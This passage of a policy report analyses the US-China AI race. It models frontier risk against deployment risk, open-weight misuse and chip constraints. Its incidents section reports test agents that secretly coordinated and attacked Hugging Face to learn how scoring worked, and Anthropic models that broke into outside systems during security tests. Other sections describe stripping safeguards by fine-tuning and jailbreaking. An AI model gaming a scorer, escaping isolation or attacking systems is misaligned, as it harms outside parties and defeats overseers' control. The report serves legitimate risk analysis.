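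If danger is proportional to effort, the change from 10 and 10 to 15 and 5 lowers it by 25 percent, raises it by 12 percent or lowers it by 6 percent, depending on the measure. The 6 percent reduction, in the expected danger from the winner, depends on that assumption. If danger grew with the cube of effort, so that doubling effort multiplied danger by eight, this measure would instead rise by 8 percent.

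The measures agree more closely in an all-pay auction, where the faster country always wins. Expected total effort falls from 10 to 3.33, and the winner's expected effort falls from 6.67 to 2.78 (also derived here).

### Harm from AI in use

A country that puts AI into its factories and hospitals does so for its own benefit, whatever its rival is doing. In an example worked out for this report, an extra unit of use is worth 10 to a country at first, and this value falls by 1 with every unit. Each unit also causes an expected harm of 2 at home and 2 abroad. The country expands its use to 8 units, where the value of another unit equals the harm at home. If it also counted the harm abroad, it would stop at 6. The rival's goals don't enter this calculation, so less intense competition to build the strongest systems would still leave the country at 8.

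When using AI is also dangerous, a less intense race reduces total risk by a smaller proportion. Suppose each unit of frontier effort adds 2 percentage points to the risk of serious harm, and each country's use of AI adds 3. If both countries value the frontier at 10, the total is 16 points. If one values it at 15 and the other at 5, the total is 13.5, a reduction of 16 percent, compared with 25 percent if only frontier effort were dangerous. If the country that values the frontier less also spreads AI more widely, so that its use adds 5.5 points instead of 3, the total returns to 16.

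When countries compete for foreign customers, each may release products early to win them. A country could then rush to deploy AI systems even if it felt little pressure to build stronger ones.

Whether the danger comes from building systems or spreading them depends on the kind of harm. A developer can lose control of a system before it has any customers, and a slower race gives the developer more time to prevent this. Misuse depends on who has access to a model and how easily they can remove its safeguards. Accidents increase with the number of uses. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million might escape notice in a laboratory, but it would appear 1,000 times a day in a product that handled a billion conversations daily.

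People can also come to depend on a system, or on the company that supplies it. A hospital that couldn't manage without a faulty model might have to keep using it. Engineers at Hugging Face met a mild form of this problem in July 2026, when they tried to investigate an attack on their systems with Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work, and the engineers switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Open weights reduce this kind of dependence, because a supplier can't withdraw a copy that a user has downloaded.

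Gan's model separates the danger of training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having a system of a given strength in use. It assumes that each accounts for half of the danger at full speed. Slower development prolongs the danger from use, but the split between the two dangers makes little difference in the calibration. Under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if use accounts for a quarter of the danger and 7 percent if it accounts for three-quarters. But the model includes only how long a system is in use, not how many people use it, and its only harm is a catastrophe.

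What companies build at the frontier also soon becomes widely available. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's centre for AI standards, compares an open model released in June 2026 with closed ones. It finds GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The lag of four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute found in this area was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

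Slowing the frontier would therefore probably delay the spread of dangerous capabilities too. But if the leaders slowed down and the developers of open models did not, the lag between them would shrink. When the strongest models found weaknesses in software, companies would then have less time to fix them before anyone could use a similar model to look for them.

### Sharing findings and releasing weights

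Spreading knowledge about AI could slow the race to build it. Gan finds that if all labs published their findings on capabilities immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, partly because no lab could get ahead.

Sharing would also change how each lab weighed the danger. When three labs work from one shared frontier, extra research by one of them advances it only a third as far as the same increase by all three. The time saved and the danger added both shrink to a third, so the lab faces the same trade-off between them as it would under a common rule.

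In the calibration, the labs then put an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, compared with 50 percent when they race. The result determines only the average, so one lab could still do most of the research.

Real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab can keep a lead by publishing late. With the strength of contest that Gan assumes, this report calculates that a four-month lead over two otherwise equal rivals would raise the lab's chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent. Labs can also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

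Open weights are also less informative than open findings, because a model may be released without the data and methods used to build it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that managing the risks of open models will require openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Releases by a company that trails the frontier do little to slow the race, because the leaders can still keep their own advances private. To get the benefit that Gan describes, the leading labs would have to share their findings with each other. They could do this without releasing any weights publicly, though they would also need to keep the findings from foreign rivals outside the arrangement.

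The release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, shows how far practice is from the ideal. In August 2026, Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model before the weights came out. Z.ai released them under a licence that allows almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. A two-week delay gives Z.ai hardly any head start, but the release did not make the stronger American models any more open.

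### After the weights are public

Gan's result leaves out misuse, which is the main objection to open weights. A company that runs a closed model can change it or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that its April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix to an open model works only where people choose to install it.

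Anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards by switching off outside filters or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Developers have tried to make models resist such fine-tuning, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fewer than 100 examples can undo that protection. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident.

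Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to later learning hazardous biological capabilities as standard methods did. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents, and that a filter used on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may be less useful against hacking, because attacking a computer and defending one require much the same knowledge.

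Clear evidence shows that people misuse open models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed in July 2026. Some creators advertise these models for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker also describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, in which the model wrote working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions.

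Closed models have some of the same weaknesses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These findings weaken the case for treating closed models as safe, but their owners can still block an account or repair a fault.

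It is less clear how much extra harm open models will cause. In autumn 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the open model GLM-5.3 was as capable of cyberattacks as Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had caused alarm in April. He added that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it.

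Lambert is calm mainly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit. This is a good reason to expect less damage than test scores suggest. The lack of reported harm is weaker evidence, because nobody monitors how people use the copies they download.

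A commentary in Lawfare argues that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors will fail, and that governments should concentrate on stronger cybersecurity. If that is right, a country that reduced its own open releases would gain little safety, because others would supply similar models.

### Where the incidents began

The best-known incident of 2026 began in July, in OpenAI's internal tests of how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had found a way to obtain the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would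 also check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible for the incident. It ran with weaker safeguards than public models because the tests were meant to measure what it could do. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents broke into dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

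OpenAI missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff decided that the tests could continue. OpenAI says that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant these exchanges were. Competition might have made staff reluctant to stop the tests, but poor communication could also explain the delay.

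Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate British government test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

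No customers were involved in any of these incidents, so a country couldn't have prevented them by selling less AI. They are evidence that building and testing stronger systems is already dangerous. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable capabilities soon, and the people using those models may not contain them even as well as OpenAI did.

Other harm began after release. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, *Fortune*, 2025). The attackers used Claude, a closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later attempts to use Claude for purposes including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic could detect these attempts because they took place on its own service.

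The most serious reported accidents in everyday use involve chatbots and people at risk of suicide. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Bereaved families have sued, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. A race for market share could make such accidents more likely by leading companies to shorten testing, but a company with no rivals could also release a chatbot that responded badly to vulnerable people.

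### What better data could show

We can't tell from the number of these reports whether building or spreading AI is more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reported incidents can rise because AI has become more harmful, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. In their example, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. A few of the 2025 reports covered large groups of users, but most described one person or one safety test.

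An incident rate depends as much on the number of records searched as on the number of incidents found. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found six runs in which Claude had broken into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million (both rates calculated here). The first rate is more useful for judging the danger of security tests, though the original search missed some tests that also had internet access.

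To compare the two sources of danger, investigators would need to know at what stage each incident began, how serious it was or could have been, and how much AI was in use at that stage. For misuse, they would also need to know whether the model was open, whether someone had removed its safeguards, and whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model. Public databases already record whether an incident occurred during development or deployment, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). But outsiders can't analyse reports that companies keep to themselves, which probably cover many of the incidents in development.

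Researchers could also check whether haste played a part by comparing records of shortened tests, postponed repairs and ignored alerts with release dates and rivals' announcements. If serious incidents in testing became more frequent when rivals were close, a less intense race would probably prevent some of them. If harm in ordinary use grew only as fast as the number of users, whatever rivals were doing, changing the goals of frontier developers would do little to reduce it.

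Researchers could also study open releases by tracking a particular kind of attack before and after the first open model capable of it appeared, and comparing it with attacks that no open model could carry out. A jump only in the first kind would suggest that open weights had added to the harm. The release of GLM-5.3 could provide one test, but closed models and defenders were also finding more software flaws that autumn, so the total number of flaws found would be a poor measure.

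Current reporting rules won't supply most of this information. The EU requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the two kinds of report go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious incidents, and doesn't require public disclosure. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate the worst cases, preferably with independent researchers.

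Even complete records could lead us to underestimate the danger of building stronger systems if most of that danger is still to come. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger in an 18-month race falls in roughly the last three months, when AI is strongest and improving fastest. Such a race would have a 71 percent chance of getting through the first 15 months without a catastrophe, but only a 35 percent chance of then getting through the last three (derived here).

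## What the United States and China are each trying to win

Different goals can calm or worsen a race only if the two countries really have them. In the usual account, as in JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), America is betting on having the most capable AI while China is betting on putting good-enough AI to work everywhere. The two governments' plans support this only in part, because both want strong models, wide use at home and customers abroad. The countries differ much more in what they spend on frontier AI. But China can't get all the chips it wants, so its lower spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest.

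### Several American definitions of winning

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* is the fullest statement of American aims. It begins with the goals of having the most powerful AI systems in the world and leading the world in applying them. The Trump administration says that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, limits AI's benefits more than any lack of good models does. The administration also wants a "try-first" culture across American industry and regular intelligence assessments of how quickly rival countries' security agencies are adopting AI.

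The administration also wants other countries to use American AI. It plans to help companies export the whole technology stack to any country willing to join an American alliance, since those countries might otherwise turn to rivals. It supports open-weight models partly because they could become global standards in business and research. At the same time, it wants tighter export controls on chips and on parts for the machines that make them. The plan therefore covers at least four of the five races that Kahl and Mitre list: to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries use.

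The government's website for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. On this view, winning users leads to dominance, whereas Aschenbrenner expected dominance at the frontier to bring everything else.

In a June 2025 speech reported by MeriTalk, David Sacks said that to win, America had to out-innovate its rivals, have far more computing power than China, and build the largest ecosystem of partners and customers. His 80 percent figure applied to the last of these, and in that speech it was a share of the world's computing power. At an event in Pittsburgh, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, he spoke instead of American companies' market share, and said that 80 percent for Huawei would mean America had done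 something very wrong. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said more directly that "the metric is market share." But Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that this share is hard to calculate. A Brazilian company running a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, for example, would add to America's share of chips but to China's share of models.

In January 2026, Sacks worried that America could lose the race if its states passed 1,200 different AI laws, Fortune (2026) reports. By June, Nusca (2026) described him as the former AI czar, though he still advised the White House. In July, a Chinese model called Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks and took first place in a ranking of models that write code for websites. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks said this put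 America in danger of losing. His reaction suggests that he doesn't measure victory by market share alone, since a single ranking would hardly matter by that measure.

President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins doesn't define the prize. His administration still seems to think there is something to negotiate. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) notes that, before a summit planned for September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping would discuss AI.

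The balance between these aims has changed. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration thought AGI was possible and feared irreversible consequences if China built it first, so it concentrated on denying China advanced chips. The Trump administration gives more weight to commercial success. AI companies encouraged this shift by arguing that export limits cost them the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. China's control of critical minerals also made Washington more reluctant to rely on denying it chips.

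Some of these aims call for opposite policies. Selling advanced chips to China increases America's share of the world market but reduces its lead in computing power. In the lottery contest, if both countries value the frontier at 10 and each unit of effort costs China twice as much as it costs America, America's expected payoff is 4.44 after subtracting the cost of its effort (derived here). If chip sales brought China's cost down to America's level, that payoff would fall to 2.5, and total effort for the frontier would rise from 3.33 to 5. America would gain only if it valued the sales and market share at more than 1.94. A country that cares more about diffusion could therefore make the frontier race more intense.

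The United States has moved to both loosen and tighten China's access to American AI technology. According to Brookings, it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (November 2026), Parekh described Washington and American AI companies trying, all within a month, to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

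### What Beijing's plans ask for

China's AI Plus policy sets targets for use. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets may be easier to meet than they sound, because the devices include phones and computers with AI features, connected cars, home appliances and wearables. People could help meet them just by replacing their phones.

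In the same document, the cabinet also supports frontier work on new model architectures, more efficient training, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. It treats these as a foundation for wider use of AI, but a company could use the same clusters to build stronger models.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, is similarly mixed. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The writer Johanna Costigan finds one modest reference to exploring paths towards "general-purpose AI", the nearest Chinese equivalent of AGI, and no mention of it in that year's government work report. Costigan concludes that Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile longer-term goal for researchers but won't stake the country's future on it. Xu was right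 that AI Plus leaves out AGI, but Chinese planners haven't ignored it entirely.

Other analysts disagree about the plan's top priority. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasises the spread of practical applications through the economy. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the government's tone surprisingly subdued, given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models by that March. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, instead sees an ambition to become the world's dominant technological power, which would require China to lead at the frontier. Bruegel's argument covers several technologies, including chips and quantum computing, so it is less informative about AGI in particular. But China has aimed for the frontier in AI since 2017, when the government set out to make the country the world's main centre of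 AI innovation by 2030.

China may also go further than a cautious plan suggests. In the DigiChina forum, Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes that China has tended to exceed its clean energy plans. It added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 in 2025. If planners treat AI the same way, a large effort could follow a plan that has only one line about general-purpose AI.

Chorzempa sees striking similarities between the Chinese and American plans. Both governments regard AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and favour open models despite the risks. Chinese planners write of storming fortified positions, while the Americans want dominance that nobody can challenge. Chorzempa thinks the biggest difference is the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to organise supplies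 of chips, data and computing power that don't depend on the United States. China therefore also aims for independence, which can conflict with reaching the frontier quickly.

### Users at home and users abroad

Both countries could reach the 90 percent adoption that AI Plus targets, so much of what the plan aims for isn't a contest. Shares of the world market, by contrast, add up to 100 percent, so one country's share can grow only if others' shares shrink. Sacks and Krishnan defined diffusion more competitively than the AI Plus targets do, although people usually describe China as the country that wants diffusion.

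China wants foreign users too. In its AI Plus document, the cabinet calls AI an international public good and promises to help countries in the Global South develop it. Osaji traces this policy to the 2017 plan, which made open sharing one of its four basic principles. In 2024, the foreign ministry began a programme to share open models, expertise and infrastructure with developing countries. Low prices also help China attract foreign users. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, China's top model until July 2026, cost about $1.71 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), compared with about $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

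These users may also help China stay close to the frontier. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the congressional commission on US-China relations, Luong (2026) explains that wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong thinks this open ecosystem helps Chinese laboratories innovate near the frontier despite their limited computing power. If so, a country can pursue the frontier partly by competing for users, and its interest in diffusion doesn't mean it has given up on capability.

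The two governments' aims therefore overlap most in foreign markets. In the earlier two-prize example's terms, both countries value diffusion highly, and the main question is how much less China values the frontier. This is less favourable than if each country had a prize to itself.

### Companies that want AGI

Companies build the frontier systems, so their aims may matter more than official plans. Costigan notes that in February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI a near-term prospect, a month after Amodei predicted an equivalent within one to two years. American companies want users as well. Anthropic hopes that in 2028 democracies will have a commanding lead in model intelligence, adoption and worldwide distribution.

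Chinese companies generally talk less about AGI, but Brookings names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. DeepSeek's models made many Americans rethink how far behind China was, and Alibaba has one of China's largest AI budgets. In Polborn's model, where the danger depends on the competitor most eager to win, one such company would be enough to cancel the benefit of a government that cared mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals. In models where every competitor adds to the danger, the different priorities of most other Chinese companies would also matter.

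The government can influence these companies without setting their goals. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes a proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres that use Chinese chips. Such policies reward companies for using domestic hardware and serving public customers, but they don't stop companies from pursuing AGI or require them to keep their models open. Chorzempa points out that Alibaba remains free to close its models under the Five-Year Plan.

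Chinese companies' training methods are further evidence that they want strong capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. MiniMax and Z.ai had already faced similar accusations. A bulletin from the commission that published Luong's paper, USCC (2026), notes that Chinese leaders had pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but had not similarly pressed them over training methods.

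However, distillation is weak evidence that a company wants to be first. A company that only wanted a cheap and useful product would also learn from the best models available, and one that relied entirely on copying would stay behind. In congressional testimony published by Brookings, Chan said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have also made real innovations. In the two-country game, distillation increases B, the payoff from coming second, because the follower gets much of the leader's capability at lower cost. The follower then has less reason to race for first place, but distillation may make the leader more hostile, especially if the leader regards it as theft.

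### A lack of chips or a lack of interest?

Private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times as large in the United States as in China. According to Stanford's AI Index, it was $285.9 billion in the United States, as MeriTalk reports, and $12.4 billion in China, as Futurism reports. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

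In the lottery contest, such a ratio would directly measure how much more one country valued the frontier (derived here). If country 1 pays c1 per unit of effort, the earlier condition becomes

V1 × g2/(g1 + g2)² = c1.

Multiplying both sides by g1 gives the amount it spends:

c1g1 = V1 × p1 × p2,

where p1 and p2 are the two countries' chances of winning. Country 2 spends V2 × p1 × p2, so the ratio of their spending is V1/V2, whatever each pays for a unit of effort. Expensive chips would leave China with less computing power for its money, but would not make it spend less than a rival that valued the frontier equally.

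This reasoning fails if China can't buy more chips at any price. Suppose both countries value the frontier at 10 and pay 1 per unit of effort, but export controls limit China's effort to 0.5. America's best response is an effort of 1.74, about three and a half times China's, even though both want the frontier equally. Each country would make the same effort as in this example if China faced no limit but valued the frontier at only 2.88.

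Nobody could distinguish these cases by spending alone, but the results would differ if the controls ended. Total effort would rise from 2.24 to 5 if China had only been short of chips, but would stay at 2.24 if China cared less about the frontier.

The 23 to 1 ratio also exaggerates the difference in other ways. It leaves out government money, such as China's new $138 billion national venture capital fund, whose main targets include AI-controlled robots. American companies can also raise capital more easily. Microsoft's spending in 2025 was about four and a half times Alibaba's planned average of about $18 billion a year.

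China's shortage of computing power is real. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then worked out which chips Huawei probably had available when each building opened. They estimate that the working buildings have as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

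SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in China. Even at the top of the estimated range, Horinger would have only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity (calculated here). Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

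The gap in chip production is larger still. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts it at about 25-fold. In a longer analysis, Epoch AI expects China to make much more of the fast memory that AI chips need, which would cut Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia an overall advantage in computing power of about 100-fold (this report's calculation).

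A comparison of data centres inside the two countries leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a report in the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The figure for 2026 is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. Companies would have less reason to rent abroad or buy smuggled chips if they could get enough computing power at home. These efforts therefore suggest that the limit holds them back, but they don't show what the companies want the chips for.

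The Chinese government's behaviour gives more support to the view that the two countries want different things. After the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect China's own chip industry. A government that wanted above all to reach the frontier first would have let its laboratories buy as many as they could. Chinese planners were also interested in applying AI throughout the economy in 2017, five years before the United States imposed its chip export controls of October 2022.

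But the shortage has shaped policy since then. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan tries to get more out of existing chips. The government wants to pool computing power nationally, stop local officials from building wasteful data centres, and move organisations onto shared cloud services. China's rate of cloud use is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Sun similarly argues that giving models away and competing on efficiency makes sense for companies when computing power is scarce.

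The shortage therefore seems to explain much of how Chinese companies compete, while the government's own choices are better evidence of a real preference. If the shortage ended, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably do more frontier research, even if Beijing's plans stayed the same.

### Is China better at spreading AI?

Much of the case for valuing diffusion comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee, distinguishes a country's capacity to invent technologies from its capacity to spread them through the economy. In Ding's wider theory, technologies with uses almost everywhere, such as electricity, make a country much more productive only after many industries have learned to use them. This can take decades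 and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few outstanding inventors. The country that makes the first breakthrough may therefore not be the one that gains the most power.

If Ding is right about AI, being first at the frontier is worth less than it seems, and the benefits of diffusion arrive too slowly for a sprint to settle the contest. People who expect AGI soon could reply that very capable AI might do much of the engineering itself, and so spread faster than electricity did. The theory doesn't imply that China is winning. Ding told the senators that China looked far from being a scientific and technological superpower once they took its capacity for diffusion into account.

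Later surveys disagree about which country uses AI more. The table shows results that CSIS compares.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Overall use (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

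The surveys differ partly because they count different things. A company can report using AI when only a few of its employees do, so China could have more organisations that use AI but a smaller share of people who do. Even in the first survey, American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented generative AI. In McKinsey's survey, 25 percent of people in Greater China regularly used AI only for work, compared with 15 percent in North America. But 42 percent of North Americans used it both at work and in private, compared with 31 percent in Greater China.

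Because China's population is larger, Microsoft's percentages imply more users there, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States. A company that wants data from as many people as possible would care about the totals, while an economist interested in productivity would care more about the percentages.

CSIS also points out that some American companies run on Chinese open models. Their use of AI counts as American adoption, though it is also an export success for China. China had about 2 million industrial robots in 2024 and the United States had 394,000, but many such robots repeat fixed movements and have little to do with recent AI. Two of the three surveys came out before the State Council announced the AI Plus targets, and the third came out only a few months after, so they can't show whether the policy is working.

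China's stated interest in diffusion is therefore clear, but whether it leads in diffusion is much less clear. Uncertainty about who leads may keep both sides competing, because each can find figures that suggest it is falling behind.

RAND proposes that the United States prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI, with a national strategy for spreading AI. Taking this advice would make the two countries' goals more alike, but it would not necessarily make the frontier race worse. Suppose China values diffusion at 0.8 and the frontier at 0.2, and the United States starts with the opposite preferences, then adopts China's preferences. If the two prizes are separate lottery contests, total effort for the frontier falls from 0.16 to 0.10, while total effort for diffusion rises from 0.16 to 0.40 (derived here).

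The rise in competition over diffusion depends on the countries pursuing the same foreign customers. If America focused on using AI in its own hospitals, schools and factories, it could reduce its effort at the frontier without starting a larger contest abroad. A strategy to win 80 percent of the world market would increase competition for those customers.

### Where each country fits in the models

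The models require a few quantities for each country, only some of which can be measured. America's lead in capability is fairly well established. Chan puts China's best AI models several months or more behind, though the AI Index found the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in one widely used ranking in March 2026. American statements and spending both suggest that the United States values the frontier prize highly. How much China values it is harder to judge, because a chip shortage limits its spending and its leading companies don't all share the government's priorities.

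Enmity, or how bad each side would consider the other's victory, is even harder to judge. Sacks said that losing the race would shift the balance of power very unfavourably, and other American officials have used stronger language. Chinese planners' emphasis on self-reliance shows that they fear depending on the United States, but not how bad they would consider an American victory that caused no disaster. While China is behind, its enmity is the quantity that matters most in the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, because it limits how cautious the leader can be.

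Both countries could lose their whole economies, and many of their people, in a disaster. Their behaviour depends on how leaders weigh such a loss against the gain from winning, and neither government has published an estimate. American growth depends heavily on AI investment. CSIS notes that without spending on information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. This dependence makes slowing down more costly for the United States without making its leaders more afraid of a disaster.

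| Quantity | United States | China | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the frontier prize | High | Medium for the government, high for some companies | Judgment, based on plans, spending and company aims |
| Value of the diffusion prize | High, especially as a share of the world market | High, both at home and abroad | Stated aims; "high" is a judgment |
| Enmity | High | Uncertain, perhaps medium to high | Judgment, with little direct evidence for China |
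| What it has to lose, compared with the prize | Large in fact, unclear in leaders' minds | Large in fact, unclear in leaders' minds | Judgment |
| Position in model capability | Ahead by months | Behind by months | Measured, though estimates of the gap vary |
| Position in computing power | Far ahead | Far behind, partly offset by renting abroad | Estimated from satellite images, chip sales and reports |
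| Position in adoption | Ahead in some surveys | Ahead in others | Measured, with conflicting results |

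## Has safety effort followed the stated goals?

If a country's goals determine how careful it is, a country that cares more about using AI than about building the strongest model should feel less pressure to cut corners at the frontier and worry more about harm from everyday use. Many analysts think China values the frontier less than the United States does, so Chinese developers should be more careful at the frontier than American ones. The public record mostly contradicts that prediction. It fits the prediction about everyday harm better, although regulation could explain that just as well as goals could.

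### How the companies score

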